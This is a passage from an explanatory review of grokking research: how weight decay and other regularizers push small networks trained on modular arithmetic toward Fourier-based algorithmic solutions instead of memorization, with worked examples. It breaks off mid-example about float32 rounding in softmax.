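# Which Regularizers Push Neural Networks toward Algorithms Rather than Memorization

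## Memorizing and algorithmic solutions, and how to tell them apart

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives the right outputs on a collection of examples, the training set. A big enough network can do this by storing the answer to each training example, or by learning weights that compute the rule the answers came from. Both kinds of network score the same on the training set, but the one that stores answers does worse on new inputs, where those answers don't help.

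A regularizer is anything an experimenter adds to training, such as a penalty or noise, that favors some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Researchers only partly know which regularizers favor the rule over memorization. Most of the evidence comes from very small networks doing arithmetic, because researchers can identify the rule from the weights of these networks.

The held-out set, also called the test set or validation set, contains examples that are not used for training. For each input, the network produces one number per possible answer, called a logit, and its answer is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. The loss measures how badly the network did. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, averaged over examples. With 113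 possible answers, uniform guessing gives a loss of ln 113, about 4.7, and a network that is confident and right has a loss close to zero. An optimizer lowers the loss by changing the weights slightly at each training step. An epoch is one pass through the training set. In many small experiments every step uses the whole training set, so each step is one epoch.

A memorizing solution is a set of weights that fits the training examples one by one and fails on held-out examples. An algorithmic (or generalizing) solution is a set of weights that computes the rule behind the data and so answers held-out examples correctly. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) give an example where the difference is easy to see. They trained a network on 1,200 random strings of thirty 1s and 0s to predict whether the first three digits contain an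 odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits are irrelevant to the rule but very useful for telling training strings apart. While the network was memorizing, it had large weights on all thirty digits. By the time it answered held-out strings perfectly, the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits had shrunk to almost nothing.

### The test bed: addition modulo a prime

The standard task in this research is addition modulo a prime p, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. Clocks do this with 12 instead of a prime, so five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The most common choice is p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained on a random 30% of them and held out the rest. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) still uses the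 same modulus and split, with about 3,830 training pairs and 8,939 held-out pairs.

The task suits this purpose because the experimenter knows the exact rule and has the whole table of answers, so the held-out score has no sampling error. The network is given each number as a separate symbol, encoded as a list of zeros with a single 1, and nothing in that encoding makes 57 closer to 58 than to 3. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) compares the task to a Sudoku: the network is given part of the table and has to fill in the blanks, and it can learn what a symbol means only from how the symbol combines with others.

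### Grokking

Power and colleagues were the first to report the effect of training on such tables for a very long time. In their best-known run, a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) learned division modulo 97 from half of all the equations. It fitted the training set almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps but showed very little sign of generalizing up to about 100,000 steps, and its held-out accuracy became nearly perfect only after close to a million. They used the name grokking for generalization that comes long after a network has fitted its training data. The number of steps in between is the grokking delay.

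The held-out loss in that run rose from roughly step 100 to step 100,000 before it started to fall. An engineer who followed the common practice of stopping training when held-out loss starts to rise would have kept the memorizing solution and never found the algorithmic one.

That run had no explicit regularizer. Power and colleagues left out weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights toward zero, to show how late generalization can come. In their wider comparison, though, weight decay helped more than anything else they tried. Grokking is not guaranteed. On the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, their networks fitted the training equations but never generalized within the allotted 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table to learn from.

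### The Fourier algorithm

Nanda and colleagues took apart a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 and found that it turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. Going once around a circle brings an angle back to where it started, which is exactly how addition modulo p wraps around. The network works in terms of coordinates on the circle, though, and it cannot simply add two angles. It goes through these steps, where k is a whole number, the frequency, and w is short for 2πk/p:

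1. The first layer, a lookup table, turns a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and b into cos(wb), sin(wb). Each pair is a point on a circle, at angle 2πka/p or 2πkb/p.
2. The middle layers multiply these coordinates and combine the products: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). The result is the point at the summed angle.
3. For each candidate answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants stored in the weights, this is only a weighted sum.
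4. The output layer adds up the results over a handful of frequencies k. The logit for c is therefore a weighted sum of terms cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), and every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a+b modulo p.

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, so the answer should be 2. With k = 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4°. The number 5 sits at 257.1° and the number 4 at 205.7°. Together they make 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, and 102.9° is two sevenths of a turn: the angle of 2. In coordinates, step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = −0.223, which is indeed the cosine of 102.9°. Steps 3 and 4 then score each candidate answer:

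| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the correct answer already scores highest, but 1 and 3 score close to it. Adding the second frequency increases the gap from 0.38 to 1.60, because the two waves both peak at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

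With p = 113, wrong answers can score much closer to the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990, which rules it out. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), but scores −0.56 at frequency 52. A network could also widen a narrow lead by scaling everything up, but that takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Pearce and colleagues give this as the reason trained networks use several frequencies.

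The evidence that the network does this is unusually strong. Nanda and colleagues found that their main network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Five cosine terms account for 95% of the variance in the full set of about 1.4 million logits (113 for each of the 12,769 pairs). For 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, a single frequency explains most of what the neuron does. These patterns could be a by-product of some other computation, so the deletion experiments are stronger evidence. Deleting every Fourier component of the logits except those of the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Deleting just the ten directions that carry the key frequencies (a sine and a cosine for each) from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than uniform guessing.

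Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this difference to the starting weights. In each neuron, the possible frequencies grow together, and the one that happens to start out large, with its input and output waves nearly aligned, comes to dominate. The paper also explains how a simpler network, with no attention layer to do the multiplication, gets the products in step 2. The network adds the two input waves and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. If that function is squaring, the result (u+v)² contains the product 2uv plus other terms. Those terms spoil a single neuron's answer, but they mostly cancel across many neurons with evenly spread phases, so the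 combined output favors the correct answer, much like a majority vote.

### Measuring which solution a network has

Held-out accuracy, the obvious measure, can mislead in both directions. The order of the inputs doesn't change a sum, so a network that treats its two inputs alike and has memorized 3 + 8 also gets 8 + 3 right. He and colleagues saw this in a network trained on three quarters of the addition table for p = 23. At the end of memorization, it was right on held-out pairs whose mirror image was in the training set and wrong on the rest. With that split, about three quarters of the held-out pairs have such a mirror image, so memorization alone can produce fairly high held-out accuracy.

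In the other direction, Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks on addition modulo 97 with 30% of the training labels deliberately wrong. The networks got 0.40% of held-out pairs right, which is below chance. Swaroop then read off each neuron's dominant frequency and phases, and replaced its weights with clean waves with the same frequency and phases. The input waves were square waves, which flip between a high and a low value, because these networks had learned that shape instead of smooth cosines. The cleaned-up networks got 95.8% of held-out pairs right. Swaroop also applied the procedure to random weights to check that it was not creating the result by itself. Still, the procedure builds in a good deal of knowledge about what the solution should look like. The experiment shows that the ingredients of the rule were in the weights, but not that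 the network was computing with them.

Nanda and colleagues introduced two measures for assessing the computation more directly. Both write the logits as a sum of waves in a and b. *Restricted loss* is the loss after deleting everything except a constant and the waves in a+b at the key frequencies. It is low once the Fourier algorithm works, even if the rest of the network still overwhelms its output. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training set after deleting only the key frequencies. A memorizing solution spreads over all frequencies, so deleting five of them barely raises its loss, whereas a network that relies on the Fourier algorithm then fails on its own training data. Both measures require the key frequencies, which come from the finished network, so they can only be used to analyze a training run after it ends.

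Two other measures need only the weights. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, runs from 0, when all frequencies have the same strength, to nearly 1, when a few have all of it. Nanda and colleagues computed it for the first-layer lookup table and for the map from neurons to logits. The inverse participation ratio, or IPR, does a similar job for single neurons. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, take the list of weights that connects a neuron to the p possible values of an input, apply a Fourier transform to get a list û, and compute

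IPR = (‖û‖₄ / ‖û‖₂)⁴ = Σ|ûⱼ|⁴ / (Σ|ûⱼ|²)².

If the strength is spread evenly over m components, the IPR is 1/m. The IPR therefore ranges from 1/p, for a list with no periodic pattern, to 1. A neuron's overall score is the average IPR of its weights for a, its weights for b and its output weights.

Doshi and colleagues also tested whether IPR relates to the network's behavior. They trained a network without a regularizer on half the table, with 35% of the training labels wrong. It memorized the wrong labels but still answered held-out pairs correctly. Its neurons fell into a high-IPR group and a low-IPR group. Removing low-IPR neurons destroyed the network's memory of the wrong labels and left held-out accuracy high, while removing high-IPR neurons did the opposite. IPR therefore distinguishes the neurons used for memorizing from those used for generalizing, and one network can contain both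 a memorizing and an algorithmic solution.

Both measures depend on choosing the right set of waves. Networks that grok modular *multiplication* look dense and disorderly under the ordinary Fourier transform, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this comes from the choice of transform. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying powers means adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. When each number is relabeled by its exponent, the Fourier transform of the same weights is sparse, and the neurons group by frequency. A low Gini coefficient or IPR may therefore mean only that the researcher has not yet found the right basis. A high value doesn't prove that a network has learned an algorithm, either. Pearce and colleagues describe a small network whose weights stayed periodic as it began to generalize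 and then went back to memorizing.

### The three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues used these measures to follow their main network through the period when its accuracy curves show no change. They divide the training run into three phases.

During memorization, up to about epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fall together. Removing the key frequencies makes no difference because the network is not using them yet. During circuit formation (a circuit is the part of a network that carries out one computation), from about epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the network shifts from stored answers to the Fourier algorithm. Training loss and held-out loss stay flat in this phase, but excluded loss climbs, restricted loss begins to fall, and the sum of squared weights falls. In the cleanup phase, from about epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the sum of squared weights and held-out loss drop sharply, and the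 Gini coefficients jump. The sudden drop in held-out loss known as grokking thus comes from the removal of the memorizing part, some time after the algorithm has formed.

The first boundary is probably less sharp than this account makes it. He et al. find that all the frequencies in a neuron are already growing during memorization, so the early network holds a distorted Fourier solution that overfits. Swaroop's replacement procedure likewise recovered substantial accuracy from networks saved when they first reached 99% training accuracy. The periodic structure seems to enter the weights before it usefully affects the logits. He et al. also found that total weight size kept growing during the first part of generalization, whereas Nanda et al. found that it shrank. The two experiments differed in architecture, modulus, training fraction and strength of weight decay, so it is hard to say which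 difference is responsible.

### Which solution, how long, how readable

Claims that a regularizer "helps generalization" or "produces interpretable networks" often conflate three questions: which solution training reaches, how long it takes to get there, and how easy the resulting network is to interpret.

The answers can vary independently. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks from different starting weights. All five finished memorizing at around epoch 1,400 and ended with the Fourier algorithm, but they took different amounts of time to form the circuit and clean up, so an experiment that stopped at a fixed epoch could have recorded some of them as failures. Readability also varied. Among their networks with more than 99.95% held-out accuracy, the Gini coefficient of the lookup table ranged from 0.20 to 0.80. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) changed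 only how strongly the training signal reached each neuron. The networks still learned the Fourier algorithm and still generalized (99.8% held-out accuracy before the change, 97.6% after), but the computation spread from the equivalent of 154 neurons in a layer of 256 to 254.

Accuracy cannot show which algorithm a network has learned. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks that solve modular addition use at least two different algorithms. The "Clock" is the procedure described above. The "Pizza" averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, and its logits carry an extra factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, so the network's output is less confident when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a measure of how little the correct logit depends on the distance between a and b, a typical Clock network scored 0.85 and a Pizza network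 scored 0.17.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, reply that Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm. They studied 703 trained networks, grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at the shape each group traces out over all inputs. Clock and Pizza networks gave nearly identical flat discs, and so did two of the original networks that Zhong and colleagues published. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise describes both as versions of a single, more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The disagreement is partly about how coarse a description can be and still count as "the algorithm". More held-out testing would not settle it, because both sides are studying networks that solve the task, and high held-out accuracy shows that a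 network generalizes but not which algorithm it uses. Identifying the algorithm requires examining the network's internals.

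## Weight decay

Most grokking experiments train with weight decay. The simplest version adds a penalty to the loss:

L = cross-entropy + (α/2)‖θ‖²

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and α sets the strength of the weight decay. The square root of that sum, ‖θ‖, is the weight norm. Most papers on grokking write λ instead of α.

The slope of the penalty at each weight is α times the weight itself. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η (which sets the size of the steps) therefore turns θ into

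(1 − ηα)θ − η × (gradient of the cross-entropy).

So every step shrinks all weights by the same percentage and also applies a correction from the training data.

Many of these experiments use the Adam optimizer instead of plain gradient descent, and with Adam it matters whether the penalty is part of the loss. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. If the penalty is in the loss, Adam divides the pull toward zero as well. If two weights are equally large but one usually has gradients a hundred times the size of the other's, the pull on the weight with larger gradients is a hundred times weaker. AdamW, a variant that Loshchilov and Hutter proposed in 2017, uses decoupled weight decay, which multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ in an operation separate from the gradient update. Nanda and colleagues used AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so the decay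 reduced each weight by 0.1% per step. At that rate, a weight that no longer helped to fit the data would shrink by half in about 690 steps.

Decay strengths are not comparable between these set-ups. λ = 1 is an ordinary setting with AdamW, but with plain gradient descent on a squared-error loss, some networks can no longer fit their training data even at λ = 0.001.

### Circuit efficiency

Weight decay shrinks all weights alike, but Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that it favors a rule over stored answers because the rule produces larger outputs from weights of the same overall size. Their argument starts with a circuit that already gets every training example right.

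Making that circuit's logits larger always lowers the cross-entropy. Suppose there are 113 possible answers and the correct answer's logit is 5 higher than each of the others. The network then gives the correct answer a probability of 57%, and the loss is 0.56. Doubling all the logits widens the gap to 10, which raises the probability to 99.5% and cuts the loss to 0.005. Minimizing the cross-entropy therefore keeps increasing the logits long after accuracy reaches 100%. But larger logits usually require larger weights, which raise the penalty. Training settles where any further increase in the weights would add as much to the penalty as it removes from the cross-entropy.

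Suppose a network contains two such circuits, one that memorizes and one that computes the rule. Their logits add up, and the loss on the training examples depends only on the sum. If the rule circuit produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm, strengthening it and weakening the memorizing circuit can lower the total loss. A circuit's efficiency is how large an output it produces for a given weight norm.

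How far the shift goes depends on how quickly the logits grow with the weights. In a simple network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c to the power κ. Varma and colleagues prove that, in an idealized model, only the most efficient circuit remains if κ is 2 or more, while every circuit still contributes if κ is below 2. With κ = 1.2 and a memorizing circuit that needs twice the norm, their formula makes the rule circuit eight times as strong as the memorizing one. The theory does not establish which case applies to real networks, but a few of their transformers ended up with intermediate held-out accuracy, which suggests that both circuits still contributed.

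Efficiency alone does not explain why generalization comes late. The full explanation has three ingredients:

1. The task allows both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, and both fit the training data.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalizing circuit develops more slowly.

Varma and colleagues checked this list in a simulation without a neural network, using two fixed lookup tables to represent the circuits. Both tables were correct on the training examples, but on held-out examples only the generalizing table was correct, and the memorizing table gave wrong answers with high confidence. Gradient descent adjusted only how strongly each table contributed to the logits. The memorizing table required twice as much norm for the same contribution. The generalizing table started with a far smaller multiplier, so its contribution grew slowly.

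With all three ingredients in place, the generalizing table began to grow noticeably at around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorizing one, so held-out loss fell late, as in grokking. In another run, the generalizing table needed twice the norm of the memorizing one instead of half. It never grew, and held-out loss stayed high. When both tables could grow equally fast, held-out loss fell together with training loss, without a delay. Varma and colleagues did not simulate the absence of a generalizing circuit, but in that case held-out loss could not have fallen. In this model, efficiency determines which solution training reaches, and the generalizing table's slow growth only creates the delay. The simulation shows that the three ingredients are enough to produce grokking, but it can't show that they cause it in a network that has to build its own circuits.

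Measurements on real networks are better evidence that, above some critical dataset size, a rule is more efficient than memorization, meaning it needs less weight to produce the same logit. Varma and colleagues trained some transformers on random labels, which a network can only memorize. They trained others on so much of the addition table that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the cosine waves of the Fourier algorithm. The weight norm needed for a given logit rose with the number of training examples in the memorizing networks but stayed the same in the Fourier networks. However, the results varied a lot with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the Fourier networks.

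They also followed the two circuits through one randomly picked run. By step 200 the network fitted its training data perfectly, and the weight norm was at its highest. By step 1,500 the norm had fallen, and the Fourier part of the correct logit had overtaken the rest. Held-out loss started to fall around step 3,500, and by step 6,000 the network generalized well. Their method of separating the two parts tends to overstate the Fourier part, so the crossover may have come somewhat later.

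Varma and colleagues derive their theory from the penalized loss but train with AdamW, so the formula describes their experiments only approximately. The theory also depends entirely on weight decay, so it doesn't explain why some networks grok without any. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent also favors efficient circuits, though more weakly, and that this effect adds to that of weight decay.

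### An example with three weights

The circuit-efficiency explanation compares two finished circuits. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) describes the path the weights take from one solution to the other. It starts with a model small enough to follow by hand, which has three inputs and three weights and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. The model's only training example is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

Any weights that add up to 3 fit this example perfectly, so the perfect fits form a plane. The weights (3, 0, 0) lie on it, with a squared norm of 9, but they get most new sums wrong. For 2 + 5 + 1, they give 6 instead of 8. The weights (1, 1, 1) also lie on the plane. Their squared norm is 3, the smallest possible for a perfect fit, and they add any three numbers correctly.

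At (3, 0, 0), decay pulls straight toward zero, in the direction (−3, 0, 0). That pull is the sum of two parts:

- (−1, −1, −1) would lower the sum of the weights and spoil the fit, so the loss pushes back and cancels it.
- (−2, 1, 1) leaves the sum at 3, so the loss does nothing to oppose it.

The weights therefore move along the plane, through (2, 0.5, 0.5) with squared norm 4.5, to (1, 1, 1). The remaining distance shrinks at each step by a fixed percentage proportional to λ, so halving λ doubles the number of steps needed to get equally close.

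Musat trained a two-weight model to add, using the example 1 + 1 = 2. After 10 steps, training loss was very low and the weights were near (0, 2). Held-out loss took a few hundred steps to fall, as the weights moved to (1, 1). Weaker weight decay made the final fit closer but delayed generalization.

Musat also proves a general result about networks that have fitted their training data perfectly. If the decay and step size are both very small, the weights stay close to the set of perfect fits and move along it in the direction that lowers the weight norm fastest. The proof assumes a squared-error loss and a smooth activation function, so it doesn't cover the widely used ReLU. Small ReLU networks trained on modular addition still behaved roughly as predicted, and their steps matched the predicted direction best while they were grokking.

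The theorem does not guarantee that the perfect fit with the smallest norm is the right rule. Suppose the true rule in the three-weight example had been "multiply the first input by 3". The training example would be the same, and decay would still move the weights from (3, 0, 0), which would now be correct, to (1, 1, 1). Weight decay leads to the true rule only when that rule is the perfect fit with the smallest norm. For modular addition with enough training pairs, the efficiency measurements suggest that it is.

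### Weight decay against other interventions

Power and colleagues compared weight decay with other changes to training on a harder task, computing products in the group S₅. The elements of S₅ are the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and the product of two rearrangements is the result of doing one after the other. The full multiplication table has 14,400 entries. For each change, they varied the share of the table used for training and recorded how well a small transformer did on the rest within 100,000 steps, with three random seeds each.

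Besides decay toward zero with λ = 1, they tried:

- steps computed from the whole training set instead of small batches
- learning rates about three times higher and three times lower than their usual one
- random noise added to the updates or to the weights
- dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units, at a rate of 10%
- decay toward the network's initial weights instead of toward zero

Every version reached 100% training accuracy within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, so they differed in what happened afterward. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize compared with most other interventions. Noise helped too, but less. Networks generalized only when the learning rate was within a range of about one order of magnitude.

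Decay toward the initial weights, which penalizes how far the weights have moved regardless of their size, was also effective, though slightly less so than decay toward zero. Power and colleagues concluded that weight decay helps partly, but not entirely, because near-zero weights suit small algorithmic tasks. Memorizing many separate answers may require moving the weights further than learning one rule does, which would explain why both kinds of decay help, but the experiment did not test this.

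Training in this comparison stopped at 100,000 steps, so a network that would have generalized later counts as a failure. Power and colleagues' division run, which had no weight decay, generalized fully only long after that point. Their S₅ results therefore show that weight decay reduces the data needed within a fixed amount of training, but not that the other networks would never have learned the rule.

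### How decay strength changes the wait

Nanda and colleagues varied only the decay strength, λ, in their one-layer transformer. Without decay, a typical network did not grok. Its excluded loss, which rises when a network starts to depend on the Fourier algorithm, did not rise, so the algorithm had apparently not formed. With λ = 1, networks took 5,000 to 10,000 epochs to grok.

For the other two strengths, the paper's text gives about 3,000 epochs at λ = 0.3 and 20,000 at λ = 3. These two numbers are almost certainly swapped, because the same sentence and the figure caption both say that weaker decay leads to slower grokking. If so, making the decay ten times stronger cut the time from about 20,000 epochs to 3,000, a little less than sevenfold.

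The strength of weight decay sometimes seemed to determine whether networks generalized at all. On addition modulo 53, where the table is much smaller, Nanda and colleagues found that networks never generalized at λ = 1 but did at λ = 5. They suggest that a small table takes little weight to memorize, so only strong decay favors the rule. Varma and colleagues' theory implies instead that the strength of decay should affect how long the switch takes but not whether it eventually happens, because it doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. The two views are compatible if the networks at λ = 1 were just very slow, which longer training could have shown.

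Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured the effect of decay strength over many more settings. Kataria trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, using AdamW and varying the width, the training fraction, the learning rate and the decay strength λ. Training broke down in 28 of the 384 settings, and 297 of the remaining 356 generalized within 150,000 steps. Across those 297 runs, the step at which held-out accuracy first passed 95% was proportional to about λ^−0.64, with a standard error of 0.05 on the exponent. Doubling the decay cuts the time by about 36%, and making it ten times stronger cuts it by a factor of 4.4.

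This time is measured from the start of training, so it includes the time needed to fit the training data. The grokking delay itself fell by more than a factor of ten as λ rose from 0.1 to 3. Weight decay also mattered less when the network trained on more of the table.

The exponent of −0.64 probably understates the effect, because the fit leaves out the 59 runs that had not generalized by step 150,000. Fewer than 60% of runs generalized at λ = 0.1, whereas nearly all did at λ = 1 and above, so leaving out the failures makes generalization at weak decay look faster than it is. Kataria interprets the difference in success rates as a threshold near λ = 1, below which networks stay stuck in memorization. But many runs below it did generalize, and the others may only have needed more time.

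Kataria also tracked the weight norm in 20 runs, 14 of which had a clear delay. In all 14, the norm fell steadily after memorization and was typically at 42% of its earlier value by the time the network generalized. Networks whose norm fell faster generalized sooner, while the starting norm made no detectable difference. This matches what the three-weight example would suggest, which is that the weights have to move along the set of perfect fits and weight decay determines how fast they move.

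### Too little and too much

The experiments with AdamW mostly found that more decay was better, up to the highest strengths they tried. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, went far enough to find the upper limit in a different set-up. They trained 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 decay strengths. Each network had one hidden layer and trained for 24,000 steps of plain gradient descent on a squared-error loss. All of them started from the same random weights and saw the same 368 of the 529 possible pairs. The runs had four possible outcomes:

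| Outcome | Accuracy | Example: learning rate, decay |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Training ends above 90%, held-out does not | 0.87, 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Grokking | Both end above 90% | 2.4, 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Forgetting | Training passes 90% but ends below it | 1.4, 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| No fitting | Training never passes 90% | 28.7, 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

"Grokking" in this table covers every network that ended up generalizing, whether or not there was a delay.

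Over most of the range, networks grokked only when the learning rate times the weight decay, ηλ, was at least about 0.00011. This product is the fraction of its size that each weight loses per step. Among networks that grokked, the step at which held-out accuracy first reached 10% was proportional to 1/(ηλ), so many of the "memorizing" networks were probably just slow to grok. The grokking example in the table reached 90% held-out accuracy at step 8,300. If the same proportionality holds for the memorization example, it would have needed about 81,000 steps, more than three times its training limit.

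Too much weight decay stops the network from fitting even its training data. Above roughly λ = 0.0008, networks ended with training accuracy of 90% or less. The network in the forgetting example reached 94.8% training accuracy, then fell to 20.4%. The same problem occurs in the three-weight model. With a squared-error loss and a penalty of λ‖θ‖², the best value for each weight is 3/(3 + λ) instead of 1. This is 0.997 at λ = 0.01, which hardly matters, but 0.5 at λ = 3, where the model's answer to 1 + 1 + 1 is 1.5.

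A high learning rate can also cause "no fitting." Above about 19, the steps were so large that training became unstable even with little weight decay.

The useful strengths lie between too little decay and too much, in a range whose width depends on the architecture. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, saw a similar sequence when 10% of the training labels were wrong. As decay rose from zero to 0.001, their network first memorized, then generalized, then generalized while ignoring the wrong labels, and finally failed to converge.

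Pracher and colleagues' inverse proportionality corresponds to an exponent of −1 for both decay and learning rate, while Kataria found −0.64 for decay and −0.50 for learning rate. Kataria left out unfinished runs and counted the time spent on fitting. Both choices make the dependence on decay look weaker, so they may explain some of the gap. The optimizers also differed, and no experiment has separated these possible causes. Pracher and colleagues found the same proportionality in a grid of 1,890 small transformers, but again with plain gradient descent.

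### Why learning continues after a perfect score

Pracher and colleagues also propose an explanation for why a network keeps learning after its training accuracy reaches 100%. Accuracy only requires the correct answer to score highest, so the outputs can still differ from their targets. With weight decay they always do, because decay keeps pulling the outputs toward zero. In this theory, the leftover error drives the network to build the features it needs for the rule.

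The theory uses the neural tangent kernel, a table that records, for every pair of outputs, how much a small training step that changes one of them also changes the other. The kernel can be broken down into patterns of outputs, each with a strength Λ (its eigenvalue) that measures how easily small changes in the weights can produce that pattern. If the kernel stays fixed and the network has one hidden layer and no biases, the share of a pattern that remains unlearned is

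2λ / (Λ + 2λ),

where λ is the decay strength relative to the scale of the loss. At λ = 1, a pattern with strength 98 has 2% of its target missing, and a pattern with strength 2 has half of it missing. The error is therefore concentrated in the patterns that the network's current features represent badly. For a network that has just memorized an addition table, Pracher and colleagues argue, these include the periodic patterns of the Fourier algorithm.

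The kernel does not stay fixed, however. The leftover error strengthens the patterns it is concentrated in, while decay weakens all of them. For a single pattern, Pracher and colleagues get

rate of change of Λ = 2λ × ( ay / (Λ + 2λ) − Λ ),

where y is how much of the pattern the correct answers contain and a is how strongly the error affects the kernel. The factor λ in front means that decay sets the pace, which gives the waiting time of about 1/(ηλ). But decay also sets the level at which growth stops, √(λ² + ay) − λ. If ay = 1, that level is 0.90 at λ = 0.1 and 0.41 at λ = 1. A network that needs a strength of 0.5 to generalize would get there with the weaker decay and never with the stronger one. The theory thus accounts for both ends of the sweep: with too little decay the features grow too slowly, and with too much they stop growing too early.

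Circuit efficiency explains why the network favors the rule circuit once both circuits exist, but takes the rule circuit's slow growth as given. In the explanation here, weight decay also helps build that circuit. This fits Nanda and colleagues' run without weight decay, in which the Fourier algorithm apparently never formed.

The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. In a network trained on addition modulo 97, periodic structure in the kernel kept strengthening long after training accuracy had leveled off, as the theory predicts. Pracher and colleagues also trained 40 pairs of networks, with the same data and starting weights within each pair. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its kernel toward that of an already trained network. These networks reached 50% held-out accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the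 others. Early changes to the kernel can therefore shorten the delay. But copying a trained network's kernel also passes on information about the finished solution, so other theories would predict a head start too.

The match with the sweep is weaker support than it looks, because Pracher and colleagues fitted the curves to the borders they observed. The sweep therefore tests the shape of the borders but not their position. The fitted values imply that the relevant pattern grows by only 0.03% between the end of fitting and generalization, and the curve also needs a correction factor of about 25. Pracher and colleagues therefore treat these values as fitting parameters rather than measurements of the kernel. The 1/(ηλ) timing isn't decisive either. As they point out, linear models whose features never change show the same timing, and so does the three-weight example, which has no features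 to learn.

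## Algorithmic solutions without an explicit penalty

In Power and colleagues' best-known grokking run, the network learned modular division without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' transformers learned modular addition only when training included weight decay or another regularizer.

The two experiments differed in several ways. Power and colleagues trained on half of the table in small random batches, which add noise to the updates. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the table and computed every step from the whole training set. Batch noise can't be the full explanation, because Power and colleagues saw some generalization in S₅ networks trained without noise or weight decay when the training set was large.

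Whether a network generalizes also depends on chance. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a network with about 12,000 weights on 80% of the addition table modulo 10, using ten random seeds for each strength of weight decay. Without decay, 20% of the runs generalized, compared with 90% at a strength of 0.1 and none at 1.0. The way computers round numbers may partly explain why generalization was less likely without decay than at 0.1.

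### Softmax collapse

Once a network has fitted its training data, larger logits still lower the cross-entropy, even if no answer changes. The easiest way to enlarge them is usually to scale up all the weights by the same factor. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey et al., 2025) calls this naïve loss minimization. In its experiments, the weight updates soon pointed largely in this direction. For the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 would mean identical directions.

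The growing logits eventually cause a rounding error. Most of these experiments use float32 numbers, which have about seven significant digits. Float32 can represent a number as small as 10⁻³⁸, but adding anything below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give an example with three possible answers, where the correct one has a logit of 9 and the others have −9:

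1. Standard code subtracts the largest logit from all three, which gives 0, −18 and −18, and then takes exponentials. The results are 1, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.
2. Their sum is 1.00000003, which float32 rounds to 1.
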